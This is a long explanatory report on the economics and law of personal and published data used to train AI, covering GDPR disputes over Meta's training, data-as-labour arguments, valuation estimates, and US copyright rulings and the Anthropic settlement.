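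The argument was about whether Meta needed users' consent to train AI on their data. The European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), requires a company to have one of six legal grounds for using personal data, including consent and "legitimate interest". noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) illustrates legitimate interest with a bank's security camera, which the bank may be entitled to use even though a thief wouldn't agree to be filmed. Meta relied on this ground, which lets users object but doesn't require a company to ask them first. According to noyb, Meta also said that objections would count only if people made them before training began.

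In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, a body of national regulators, accepted that legitimate interest could justify training AI models on personal data. The DPC later approved Meta's revised plan and required a report on its safeguards by October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *DPC approves use of users' public personal data for Meta AI training*. Meta said it would start training on 27 May 2025, and noyb sent it a cease-and-desist letter, as Arab News' *Meta faces row over plan to use European data for AI* reported.

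A German consumer association asked a court in Cologne to stop the training, but the court refused on 23 May. According to Freshfields (2025), a law firm that found the decision convincing, the court held that the plan complied with the GDPR by the standards of interim proceedings. One of noyb's complaints, filed on 6 June 2024, ended with a DPC decision on 16 March 2026, and noyb lists that case as lost.

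On 18 March a court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator had imposed on OpenAI in 2024, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

Chatbot makers also train on conversations, and Anthropic's training data includes those of users who have chosen to allow it. This permission is closer to consent than a right to object is, but how much it means depends on how clearly the company asks and which answer it preselects.

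### Agreement, payment, gain and loss

Meta's legal position strongly suggests that its European users didn't agree to AI training. A company relies on legitimate interest when it doesn't have consent, and the rulings in Meta's favour mean that it didn't need any. In a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany commissioned by noyb, 7% wanted the company to use their data for AI training, 66% didn't and 27% were unaware of the practice, according to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025). noyb is a party to the dispute, but that doesn't easily explain such a wide gap. If Meta had asked for permission, few users would probably have given it.

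Meta didn't pay users money when it began training AI on their posts. They already had its free service, so it is difficult to count that as payment for the new use. Chatbot subscribers who allow training even pay the company they supply with data.

The companies' gain is clearest in advertising, which provides most of Google's revenue and nearly all of Meta's. Lucas notes that this money comes largely from other businesses, for which advertising is a cost. Some of Google's gain may therefore come at the expense of the shoe shop rather than the runner. The gain from training is harder to trace. Meta has released its Llama models as free downloads, so it can't earn from them simply by charging for copies.

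What users lose is the most disputed of the four. Lucas observes that if someone spies on him and writes down what he does, his behaviour is still his. Zuboff argues that users lose the power to decide what others know about them. She thinks it is misleading to say that privacy has eroded, because the companies now make choices that individuals used to make for themselves.

If noyb is right about the time limit on objections in the dispute with Meta, a Facebook user who first heard of the plan in June 2025 could no longer keep her old posts out of the training that had already begun. She could still delete them from her page, but Meta could hardly remove their influence from a model that other people had downloaded.

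noyb has suggested what such a loss might cost in court. At €500 for each of Meta's roughly 400 million monthly users in Europe, damages would come to €200 billion. The €500 is an assumption about what a court might award, and noyb was still deciding whether to bring the case.

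## What one person's data is worth

Estimates of what one person's data is worth range from a fraction of a cent to $5,000 a year. Some are calculated by dividing a company's income among its users, and others are the price a buyer paid for a single record. A record can sell for almost nothing even when the company makes billions from the whole collection. The €500 per user that noyb suggested was for damages, not the value of the data.

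### Data as labour

In *Who Owns the Future?* (2013), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that anyone who contributes to an online service should receive a tiny payment whenever somebody benefits from the contribution, even if it is a small edit to a Wikipedia article. A review in *Reason* quotes his hope that people would earn "royalties on tens of thousands of little contributions" over a lifetime.

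*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Arrieta Ibarra, Goff and colleagues including Lanier and Glen Weyl, developed this into an economic argument. Weyl made a similar case with Eric Posner in *Radical Markets*. The paper contrasts "data as capital", where companies collect data as a by-product of what people do online and keep the return, with "data as labour", where the return goes to users and encourages them to supply more and better data.

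One reason Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues give is inequality. Workers have traditionally received 60–70% of income, but the researchers estimate that the share at the largest technology companies is a small fraction of that. They call their estimates primitive. A WVPE radio report on Weyl's ideas compared Facebook with Walmart. Facebook was then worth about twice as much, but it had about 25,000 employees in all, while Walmart had more than a million in the United States.

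Their other reason is productivity. Free services collect plenty of data about what people watch and buy, but much less about how they do their jobs. A skilled translator has little reason to correct a machine's mistakes without pay, so the company relies on whoever happens to click. Developers have since begun to pay for this kind of expertise. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe Mercor, which connects AI developers with specialists who create training data and has annual revenue of about $450 million. This suggests the argument was right about skilled work, but it doesn't show that ordinary clicks are worth buying.

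Companies can pay little for data even if it is valuable, and Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues attribute this to monopsony, a market in which a dominant buyer can hold down the price it pays. The buyer's power depends on how many sellers leave when it pays less, which economists measure as the elasticity of supply. If a 10% pay cut drives away 5% of workers, the elasticity is 0.5. In the textbook model, the most profitable wage is then only a third of what the last worker adds to revenue. They report elasticities well below 1 on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where companies post small paid tasks, and even lower ones for a Microsoft programme that gave people loyalty points for searching on Bing.

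The Bing result counts against the productivity argument. People search because they want to find something. At an elasticity of 0.1, for example, doubling the reward would bring only about 7% more searches. If the supply of most data responds as little to rewards, paying for it would mainly move money from companies to users. That might be fair, but it wouldn't give AI developers much more data to train on.

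Lanier and Weyl both worked at Microsoft, which relied less on free data than Facebook and Google did. Their paper acknowledges that Microsoft might benefit if users came to see themselves as producers.

### From a fraction of a cent to $5,000

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues don't say how much each person would receive, but in a New York Times article Lanier valued a four-person household's data at around $20,000 a year. *How do you value data?* (2019), a post on Technology Liberation Front, a blog that opposes technology regulation, compares this with much lower figures. In *Should Big Tech Own Our Personal Data?*, the political writer Steven Hill calculated what Facebook's users would get if the company shared its profits equally among them.

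| What the figure measures | Amount | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Lanier's estimate, per member of the household | $5,000 a year | Technology Liberation Front |
| Facebook's revenue per user in the US and Canada, 2018 | $112 a year | Technology Liberation Front |
| Facebook's profits divided among 2 billion users | about $9 a year | Hill |
| A Dutch student's auction of all his personal data | €350 once | Technology Liberation Front |
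| An advertiser's typical payment for a profile | half a cent | Technology Liberation Front |
| One journalist's sale of his location, health and Facebook data | 0.3 cents | Technology Liberation Front |

Lanier's figure is about 45 times what Facebook earned from four North American users, so Facebook couldn't have paid it. It makes more sense as a guess about a future economy. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues thought that data labour might become a significant part of national income if AI automated as many as half of all jobs. Businesses of every kind would then have to provide the money.

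The $112 isn't a clean measure of data's value either. Facebook sells advertisers some of its users' attention, and it would earn something from that even if it knew nothing about them. It also has to pay for engineers and servers.

The lowest prices reflect what data is worth to outsiders, but it is often worth much more to a company that already deals with the person. When part of the casino company Caesars went bankrupt, its customer loyalty programme was valued at nearly $1 billion, more than any other asset in the dispute. Yet an official report warned that the programme would be hard to sell, because another casino would struggle to combine it with its own. Similarly, a journalist may offer his records to strangers for 0.3 cents, but Facebook can do far more with them because it also has his friends' records.

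Technology Liberation Front also estimates what users get in return. It multiplies 20 hours a month on Facebook by an average hourly wage of $28 and concludes that people value the site at about $6,700 a year. That figure is probably far too high, because someone scrolling in a supermarket queue isn't turning down paid work.

Even if everyone agreed on a price, requiring companies to pay it might not help their customers. Digitopoly's *It is far from clear that requiring payments for data makes sense* (2018) argues this with a simple model of a monopoly. Suppose a subscription is worth $10 a month to a customer, but sharing her data bothers her as much as losing $2. The company can charge her $8. If a law makes it pay her $3 for the data, it can raise the subscription to $11, so she still pays $8 overall.

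If a free service funded by advertising has to pay users for their data, it can't offset the payments by raising a subscription price, so users can gain. But the company may also collect less data, much as a minimum wage can lead an employer to hire fewer people. Digitopoly points out that some users would then be worse off, because they like what the service does with their data.

The subscription argument can hold without a monopoly, because any company that sells a service to someone and buys that person's data can treat the two as one transaction. It is much weaker for authors. If a developer has to pay a novelist who doesn't subscribe to its chatbot, it can't recover the money by charging her more.

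### Two tests of whether supplying data is work

In *Is Data Labor?* (2024), Julian Jonker, who teaches business ethics at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the law might reasonably treat scrolling as labour. He also explains why many people find that description odd, and he applies two tests.

The first is the everyday idea of work, which Jonker calls the folk conception. He imagines an investment analyst and a professional player practising the same manoeuvre in the video game Call of Duty, the analyst to relax and the professional for his job. When their families call them to dinner, only the professional can reasonably answer that he is busy. People give work this priority because they think of it as important and effortful, and they think it deserves pay for the same reasons. Most data contributions don't count as work in this sense. A professor who types keywords into a search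 engine is working for her university, but few people would say she is also working for Google.

Jonker doesn't think this settles the matter, since everyday ideas of work long left out housework and caring for relatives. For his second test, he asks why the law protects workers and whether users are in a similar position. Most people need a steady income, and a company can usually replace a worker more easily than she can replace her job. Her contract can't list every task in advance, so her employer has open-ended authority over her. Together, these facts leave her with little bargaining power.

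Jonker argues that internet users are in much the same position. Nearly all of them give up data, losing one of them hardly affects a platform, and the terms of service allow the platform to find new uses for the data later. Data passes this test, so he recommends exploring protections like those in labour law, including ways for users to bargain together. Giving each person ownership of her data wouldn't be enough, because most people would probably sell it or give it away on terms much like today's.

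On this view, the low value of one person's data is a reason to protect her. If Facebook lost $5,000 whenever a user left, she could negotiate for herself.

The comparison between users and employees is limited because quitting Facebook mostly means losing touch with people, whereas quitting a job may leave someone unable to pay her rent. Having little power to negotiate doesn't make users employees either, since the same is true of bank and airline customers. Jonker's second test shows that some remedies from labour law might suit users, but not that anyone owes them a wage, and his conclusion is mainly about regulation.

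His tests also give different results for the other people who supply AI's data. A paid rater passes both. A novelist who spent four years on a book easily passes the first, even if she has never dealt with an AI company.

### What people lose when someone copies their data

A weak bargaining position can explain why people receive little for their data, but they may not have lost anything by supplying it. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti build their theory on the fact that data is non-rival, which means that data, unlike an X-ray machine, can be used by many people at the same time. If two hospitals each have 10,000 labelled X-rays and share them, both can train a diagnostic program on all 20,000, and neither has to give any up.

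This leads to what economists call increasing returns. Twice as many hospitals with twice as many machines can treat twice as many patients. If they also have twice as many X-rays to learn from, and every hospital can use all of them, each diagnosis can be better too.

Jones and Tonetti (2020) conclude in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* that society can gain when many companies use the same data. But a company that owns data may hoard it for fear that a competitor will use it to build something better. If consumers owned the data, they could weigh their privacy against the money from selling the data to several companies. In the model, consumer ownership comes close to the best possible outcome. They note in *Consumers should own their data* that companies typically own the data by default in the United States.

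Jones and Tonetti propose something that sounds like what many critics of data extraction want, but for quite different reasons. Critics usually object that companies take too much data. Jones and Tonetti also worry about privacy, but their more distinctive complaint is that companies don't share enough of the data they have.

Data is non-rival, so the translator in the earlier example can't claim that she lost her glossary when a company copied it. But copying can take away someone's chance to be the only seller. Suppose a birdwatcher has spent 20 years recording rare owls, and one developer would pay her $50,000 for exclusive use. If every developer copies the recordings from her website first, she still has all of them, but nobody will pay for exclusivity. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas observe that buyers pay more for exclusive access, and that data loses value as more buyers get it.

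They also describe data that becomes less useful when people reuse it. A set of test questions can measure how well a model reasons only if the model hasn't trained on the answers. Once the questions and answers have spread across the web, researchers need to write new ones. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous?* objects that Jones and Tonetti's conclusions depend on how they define data and rivalry. The owls and the test questions show why the definitions matter. Any number of people can use a file, but only one can be its sole owner, and a test becomes much less useful as its answers spread.

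*Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) argues that competition pushes the price of information towards zero because a copy costs almost nothing to make. Companies that can gather and process information on a large scale then capture most of its value, and other people have little reason to produce more of it. Data is also hard to sell because a buyer can't judge a dataset without looking at it, and a buyer who has looked may already have a copy. The data can therefore be worth a great deal to society even if its producers can hardly sell it.

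### How other people's data lowers the price

Data about one person often reveals something about others, which is another reason for its low price. If a woman's neighbours share their electricity records, a company can make a fair guess about hers. Economists call this effect on others an externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) shows that data externalities push prices down, because people have less reason to protect information that other people's data has already revealed.

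A small example, with numbers invented for this report, shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a platform wants to estimate a trait of two users, such as how much each will spend on travel next year. The two users' values each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is r. Each user's data shows her value plus random noise, also with a variance of 1.

The platform's knowledge of user 1 can be measured by how much of the uncertainty about her trait it removes, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). With the best linear estimate, this is:

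- 1/2 if it has only user 1's data, since half the variation in her record is noise
- r²/2 if it has only user 2's data
- 2/(4 − r²) if it has both

If r is 0.9, user 2's data alone reveals about 0.41 of what there is to know about user 1, and both users' data together reveal about 0.63. User 1's own data therefore adds only about 0.22. It would add 0.50 if user 2 kept her data private.

Now suppose each user would want $10 to give up all her privacy, and proportionally less to give up part of it. User 1 would ask for $5 if nobody else shared. If she expects user 2 to share, she will accept $2.22, because refusing would protect little. User 2 reasons the same way, so the platform can buy both records for $4.44. Yet each user loses 0.63 of her privacy, so their combined loss is about $12.54.

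If there were very many users, all correlated with one another at 0.9, user 1's own record would add less than 0.01, and she would sell it for about nine cents. Prices this low are common in real data markets, although this example alone can't show that externalities caused them.

The price of a record reflects only what it adds to all the others, so a low price doesn't show that the data has little social value. Suppose a platform buys records from two users, and complete knowledge of a user is worth $8 to it. The platform gains about $10.03 from both records, but the users lose $12.54 of privacy, so the trade makes the three of them worse off overall. If complete knowledge is worth $20 instead, the platform gains about $25.08 and the trade creates value. The platform pays each user $2.22 in both cases.

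Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues worry that people will share too much data. They identify conditions under which closing a data market would make people better off. Competition between platforms doesn't correct the low prices paid for data and may make matters worse. They propose instead that people share data through a mediator. In the working paper version of their *Too Much Data*, only some users value their privacy, so someone who doesn't mind being tracked may expose a friend who does.

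This can be true even if Jones and Tonetti are right that companies share too little, because the two theories describe different steps. People may give a platform too much data because their neighbours already have, and the platform may then refuse to let a hospital use it.

Externalities also make the price at which people sell their personal information a less reliable measure of what privacy is worth to them. Technology Liberation Front cites a study in which most participants gladly sold personal information for 25 cents. They may not have cared about privacy, or they may have assumed, often correctly, that some company already had the information.

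### Dividing the value among contributors

If two people have posted the same explanation of how to fix a tap, an AI developer needs one copy in its training data, but not both. Paying each person only for what their copy adds to the rest of the data would therefore give both of them nothing.

The Shapley value, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, is the standard way to avoid this result. It imagines the contributors arriving in every possible order, and pays each person the average amount she adds when she arrives. For contributor i, the formula is:

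φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of contributors and v(S) is the value of what a group S can produce. The sum covers every group without contributor i, including the empty one. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, and the second is the value i adds to S.

In a hypothetical example, A and B have the same text, worth $6, and C has a different text, also worth $6, so together they can produce $12. A adds $6 if she joins before B and nothing if she joins after. Each happens in half of the possible orders in which the three could join, so her share is the average, $3. B also gets $3, and C gets $6. A's marginal contribution, meaning what the group would lose if only she left, is zero because B would still have the same text.

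This division seems reasonable, but it depends on who counts as a contributor. If the texts are worthless without a developer to train the model, and the developer is included in the calculation, A and B get $1 each, C gets $3 and the developer gets $7. The method also rewards duplication. If the developer is left out and A registers her text under two names, the formula counts three people with the same text and gives each of them $2, so A collects $4 and B's share falls to $2.

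The calculation also quickly becomes impractical. Thirty contributors can form more than a billion different groups, and finding the exact values could mean training a model for each group. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) describes a shortcut proposed by Weyl and Raul Castro Fernandez. Developers already choose how much of their training data comes from each source, and those proportions could determine how to divide the money. Scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its training data grows, could indicate how much money there is to divide. A developer could use this method to decide how much to set aside for books as a group, but would need another rule to divide that sum among individual authors.

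RadicalxChange, which campaigns for paying people for their data, also describes a 2021 Anthropic memo that a copyright lawsuit made public. The memo, whose authorship is unclear, proposed giving data producers a share of the profits from models they had helped to train, held as equity in proportion to what they contributed. According to RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought collective action problems might get in the way. A company that pays for data has higher costs than competitors that train on the same material for free. RadicalxChange says no AI company has publicly proposed such a plan.

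The payments might be small in any case. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November. If the company had set aside 10% of this, or $1.7 billion, and divided it equally among a billion people whose writing might have helped to train its models, each would have received $1.70 for the quarter.

The result depends mostly on the two round numbers. The 10% share for contributors has no basis in the economics of data, and a 50% share would raise the payment to $8.50. The number of recipients matters more. If the same money went to a million professional writers, each would get $1,700. By comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay about $3,000 per book, before deductions, to settle a lawsuit over pirated copies, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed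 Class Action Settlement*. The calculation also covers only one company, and similar payments from its competitors would add to the total.

The $1.70 comes from revenue, not profit. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, so a scheme that shared only operating profit would have paid nothing. The memo's proposal to give contributors equity could still have left them with something valuable, because investors will pay for shares in a company that is losing money.

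## Published works taken for training, and what courts have said

Anthropic's settlement pays roughly $3,000 a book for how the company obtained the books, not for training a model on them. US judges have treated getting a copy and training on it as separate acts, and book authors have so far had much more success in court when challenging how the copies were obtained.

### How writing becomes a corpus

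A crawler starts from a list of web addresses, saves each page and adds the page's links to the list. Much of what it saves is menus, error messages and copies of the same page, so developers filter it heavily. For C4, a public collection that Google researchers built from one month of Common Crawl, software kept only lines ending in a punctuation mark, deleted repeated passages and dropped every page containing a word from a list of obscenities. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge et al., 2021) found that the obscenity rule disproportionately removed writing by and about minorities.

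Nobody filtered for permission. When The Washington Post examined C4 in 2023, it found the copyright symbol more than 200 million times.

A website's owner can use a short text file called robots.txt to list crawlers and the pages they should avoid. The file is only a request, which crawlers can ignore. It has no effect on copies they made earlier, and it doesn't help a novelist whose book somebody else has posted.

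Developers particularly want books, which are edited and stay coherent over hundreds of pages. Few recent books are legally available on the open web, but "shadow libraries" such as LibGen offer millions of pirated copies. According to the June 2025 ruling in Bartz v. Anthropic, the company downloaded about 197,000 books in the Books3 collection, then at least five million copies from LibGen and two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. The ruling quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on avoiding a "legal/practice/business slog". Anthropic later bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. Meta considered buying licences but downloaded books from shadow libraries instead.

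### The charge of enclosure

Suppose thousands of gardeners spend years answering one another's questions on a free forum. A company then copies the forum, trains a model on it and charges $20 a month for a chatbot that gives gardening advice. Critics compare this with the fencing of common fields. In The Guardian in 2023, the writer Naomi Klein accused the richest companies in history of seizing human knowledge and "walling it off inside proprietary products".

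Defenders of AI companies reply that data is non-rival, so anyone can still read the gardeners' posts after a crawler has copied them. They also argue that a model learns patterns from the posts much as a person learns by reading, which nobody thinks removes anything.

The forum may still suffer, because people who can ask a chatbot have less reason to visit. *Large Language Models Reduce Public Knowledge Sharing on Online Q&A Platforms* (Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, 2024) compares Stack Overflow, where programmers answer questions in public, with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25% relative to those sites. Answers that would once have helped others with the same problem now stay in private chats. Crawling also costs websites money. The Wikimedia Foundation,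 which runs Wikipedia, reported in 2025 that bots made up 35% of its page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic.

These are real losses to a shared resource, but Stack Overflow's decline doesn't show that taking the posts was wrong. Programmers would probably have left just as fast if OpenAI had paid for every answer it trained on.

Models learn patterns, but they can also memorise passages from their training data. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested what one of Meta's Llama models had memorised. They gave it passages from books and calculated the probability that it would continue each one word for word for the next 50 tokens. That probability was at least one half for 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, but for only 0.13% of *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel by Richard Kadrey. How much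 a model memorises therefore depends on the book, and probably on how often its text appears online.

Courts have disagreed about whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In November 2025 the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the photographs used to train it, because it didn't store them. A week later a court in Munich held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of the lyrics to nine German songs, which ChatGPT could recite.

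The comparison to enclosure fits some works better than others. Wikipedia and the gardeners' forum resemble a common field. A new novel doesn't, because copyright already lets its owner keep people out, and her complaint is that a company used her book without permission. In *The Second Enclosure Movement and the Construction of the Public Domain* (2003), the legal scholar James Boyle argued that copyright and patents were themselves enclosing ideas and facts that everyone had been free to use. Anyone who opposes enclosure therefore has some reason to hesitate before asking for stronger copyright.

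### Two rulings in one week

US law allows some copying without permission as "fair use". Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original, how much of it the copier took, and the effect on the market for it. The purpose counts in the copier's favour if it is transformative, meaning that the copy does something new. The usual example is a critic quoting a novel in a review.

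In Bartz, Judge William Alsup ruled on 23 June 2025 that training Claude on books was "exceedingly transformative" and was fair use. He compared the model to a reader who hopes to become a writer. He said the case would have been different if the authors had alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books. He also allowed the scanning of the printed books, since Anthropic had bought each one and replaced the paper copy with a file.

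The court treated the pirated copies differently, holding that a possible lawful use later didn't excuse taking them. Anthropic had kept them in a permanent library, including books it had decided not to train on. AP (2026) likewise summarizes the ruling as finding that training wasn't illegal but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books.

Two days later, in Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but suggested that companies in its position would often lose. He wrote that the 13 authors had "made the wrong arguments". They had claimed that Llama could reproduce their books, but their own expert couldn't get more than about 50 words out of it. They had also claimed that they lost the fees Meta should have paid to license their books for training. Both judges rejected this kind of harm as circular, because Meta would owe those fees only if training was not fair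 use.

Chhabria thought the right argument was market dilution. Suppose one of the gardeners has written a guide to growing tomatoes, and people use a model trained on it and many similar books to produce 500 new guides in an afternoon. None copies a sentence of hers, but together they push her book far down the search results. He thought this might be the most important kind of harm in such cases, and that it threatens unknown writers more than famous ones. The authors had offered almost no evidence of it.

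Alsup had dismissed a similar complaint, saying that teaching schoolchildren to write well also leads to competing books. Chhabria called the comparison inapt, because teaching schoolchildren doesn't let one person produce countless books with very little effort.

Chhabria is right that scale matters, but his theory has a gap. Copyright protects particular works, and the harm to the gardener hardly depends on whether her guide was in the training data. If a developer left it out, the model could still provide plenty of information about tomatoes. Her loss comes from the combined use of thousands of books, so it is difficult to prove in a lawsuit about hers alone.

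### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

The first US appeals court to rule on AI training decided a case about a different kind of AI, a search engine for lawyers. A start-up called Ross Intelligence built it to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Judges' opinions are public, but Westlaw's editors add headnotes, which are short summaries of each point of law.

Ross needed examples of good answers to legal questions. According to Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, a contractor wrote about 25,000 memos to provide them. For example, a headnote on when landlords may enter a flat could become the question "When may a landlord enter a flat?" The memo would contain four to six passages from judges' opinions, each labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The "great" passage was most often the one that Westlaw had linked to the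 headnote. Ross's program learned from these labels which passages answered which questions.

Ross's users never saw the headnotes. In 2023, the trial judge declined to settle the fair use question without a jury. He changed his mind in *Memorandum Opinion* (Bibas, 2025) and ruled for Thomson Reuters, finding that Ross had copied 2,243 headnotes.

The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld that ruling on 29 September 2026. It held that the headnotes were original enough for copyright because editors had to choose which point to summarise and how. Ross had also aimed to replace Westlaw. It advertised against it at similar prices, and some law firms switched. According to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026), the court treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product and called the use "minimally transformative at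 best".

Montgomery-Reeves called the Ross case "no more than an ordinary copyright case". She noted that Ross's AI was not generative, because it created no new expression and only returned passages that judges had written. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) had pointed out in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that headnotes are also less creative than the works in the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and that Ross competed more directly with its source.

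Even so, other courts could adopt the Third Circuit's method. Alsup gave great weight to the difference between learning from a book and copying it, while the Third Circuit focused on what the finished product was for. By that standard, a chatbot trained on novels might still be transformative, since few people use one instead of buying a particular novel. A chatbot that summarises this morning's news for people who would otherwise have read a newspaper is much closer to Ross.

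Lawyers expect parties in the pending suits to test the court's reasoning almost at once, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, says in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* that the court's analysis should worry those defendants. Authors Alliance objects in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court misunderstood merger. Under that doctrine, nobody can own a sentence if there are only a few ways to express the idea in it. The objection is reasonable for headnotes, which often follow the judge's wording.

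The decision doesn't bind the California courts hearing many of the generative AI cases. In *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, Williams (2026) found that the question was still unsettled as of 5 November.

The case is an awkward victory for creators. Ross shut down in 2021, blaming the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Thomson Reuters owns the copyright in the headnotes its editors write and has trained its own AI search tool on them. The ruling gives the editors no claim to a share of the tool's earnings.

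### Dividing $1.5 billion

Anthropic settled Bartz after Alsup's ruling because it still faced a trial over the pirated copies. US law sets damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work that someone deliberately copies. For the 482,460 works that the settlement covers, that comes to about $362 million to $72 billion.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the Anthropic settlement on 20 July 2026. The figures below come mostly from the *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) and *Anthropic Settlement Update* (Writer Beware, 2026).

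| Step | Amount per work |
|---|---|
| $1.5 billion divided among all 482,460 listed works | $3,109 |
| After about $122 million in fees and costs, if owners had claimed every work | $2,855 |
| After fees and costs, divided among the 440,490 works claimed by April 2026 | $3,127 |
| An author's half of that, if a publisher takes the other half | $1,564 |

The lawyers first asked for $300 million and received about $101.5 million. Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* (2026) puts this at $2,953 an hour. The three class representatives, whose names were on the lawsuit, received $15,000 each.

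Payment is arriving in instalments. The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement website said the first would cover about 70% of each award and go out in the week of 23 November. *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the first payment came to $2,203.56 per work.

Most of the books Anthropic downloaded are not on the list. It took more than seven million copies, though many were duplicates. To qualify, a book needed a standard identification number and a US copyright registration. The registration had to be made within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded the book or within three months of publication. Many authors never register, and publishers sometimes forget. One author quoted by Writer Beware said a publisher had failed to register three of the author's books and would now collect half the money for the two it had registered.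 Garzanti, Longanesi and several other Italian publishers asked the court to widen the list, but it refused.

Owners of unlisted books can still sue, but those who didn't register their copyright in time usually can't claim the fixed damages that made Anthropic settle, and would have to prove what the copying cost them.

Writer Beware calls publishers the big winners. Bloomsbury has 14,087 titles on the list, so at $1,500 each it can expect about $21 million. Its authors should receive about the same total, divided among them at $1,500 a book. The equal split is only the default, and authors whose rights have returned to them keep the full payment. Educational books have no default split, and contracts determine the shares. The Textbook and Academic Authors Association told the judge in October that the dispute process was confusing, buggy and biased towards publishers, according to PayAuthors'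 *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026).

Owners opted out for only 1,802 works, which suggests that most preferred the deal to a lawsuit. A hundred authors and publishers who opted out have since sued, including the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel. Veltman (2026) reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* that some who stayed in still consider the money small compensation for a continuing threat. Two law firms are appealing their exclusion from the fees, according to Law360's *Firms Cut From $101M Anthropic Atty Fees Appeal To 9th Circ*. A class member has also appealed, partly over the exclusion of unregistered books.

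Faisal's description of the payment as a price for text used to train Claude is doubtful, because Anthropic told the court that it had not trained any of its commercially released models on the LibGen or Pirate Library Mirror collections. The settlement covers past copying and training, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. Authors can still sue over anything Claude writes and over Anthropic's later conduct.

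The price of a book is a better guide to what authors can expect from Alsup's ruling. Under the ruling, Anthropic could have bought a copy of each listed work, scanned it and trained on the scan. At $15 each, the copies would have cost about $7.2 million, less than 0.5% of the settlement. An author might have earned a dollar or two in royalties from a new copy and nothing from a second-hand one.

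### Closed websites and licences

Many website owners have restricted the use of their content without waiting for the courts. Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, examined the rules of 14,000 web domains that supply common training collections. In the year to April 2024, restrictions in robots.txt closed off about 5% of the text in C4, one of these collections, and more than 28% of the text from its most important and best-maintained sources. With terms of service included, restrictions covered 45% of C4.

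The bargain between publishers and search engines has weakened. Newspapers let Google copy their pages because Google sent them readers. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, estimated that in June 2025 Google's crawler fetched 14 pages for every visitor it referred. The figure was 1,700 for OpenAI and 73,000 for Anthropic. Cloudflare may overstate the gap, since it can't trace many visits from phone apps, but the difference is very large. In July, Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges AI companies for each page they crawl.

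Blocking seems to do developers little harm. Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, trained small language models with and without data from sites that had opted out by January 2025. Leaving those sites out made almost no difference to general knowledge, though a model trained without the major biomedical publishers did worse on medicine. If larger models behave the same way, medical publishers have bargaining power that ordinary bloggers lack.

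Amazon reportedly agreed to pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year to license its work. The academic publisher Taylor & Francis sold Microsoft access to its catalogue for an initial $10 million, and some of its authors complained that nobody had asked them. The HarperCollins deal was more generous, since it let each author refuse and paid those who agreed $2,500 for a licence of only three years. That is more than an author who splits the Bartz payment will get. But most of the major deals that Oderinwale and Kazlauskas examined paid nothing to the original creators.

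### Who would gain from stronger copyright

Some fierce critics of the technology industry doubt that copyright will help writers. The novelist Cory Doctorow compares giving creators more copyright to giving a bullied child more lunch money. A handful of large publishers, record labels and platforms control access to audiences, so they can demand any new right as a condition of doing business. If training required a licence, the next standard contract would probably give the publisher the right to grant it.

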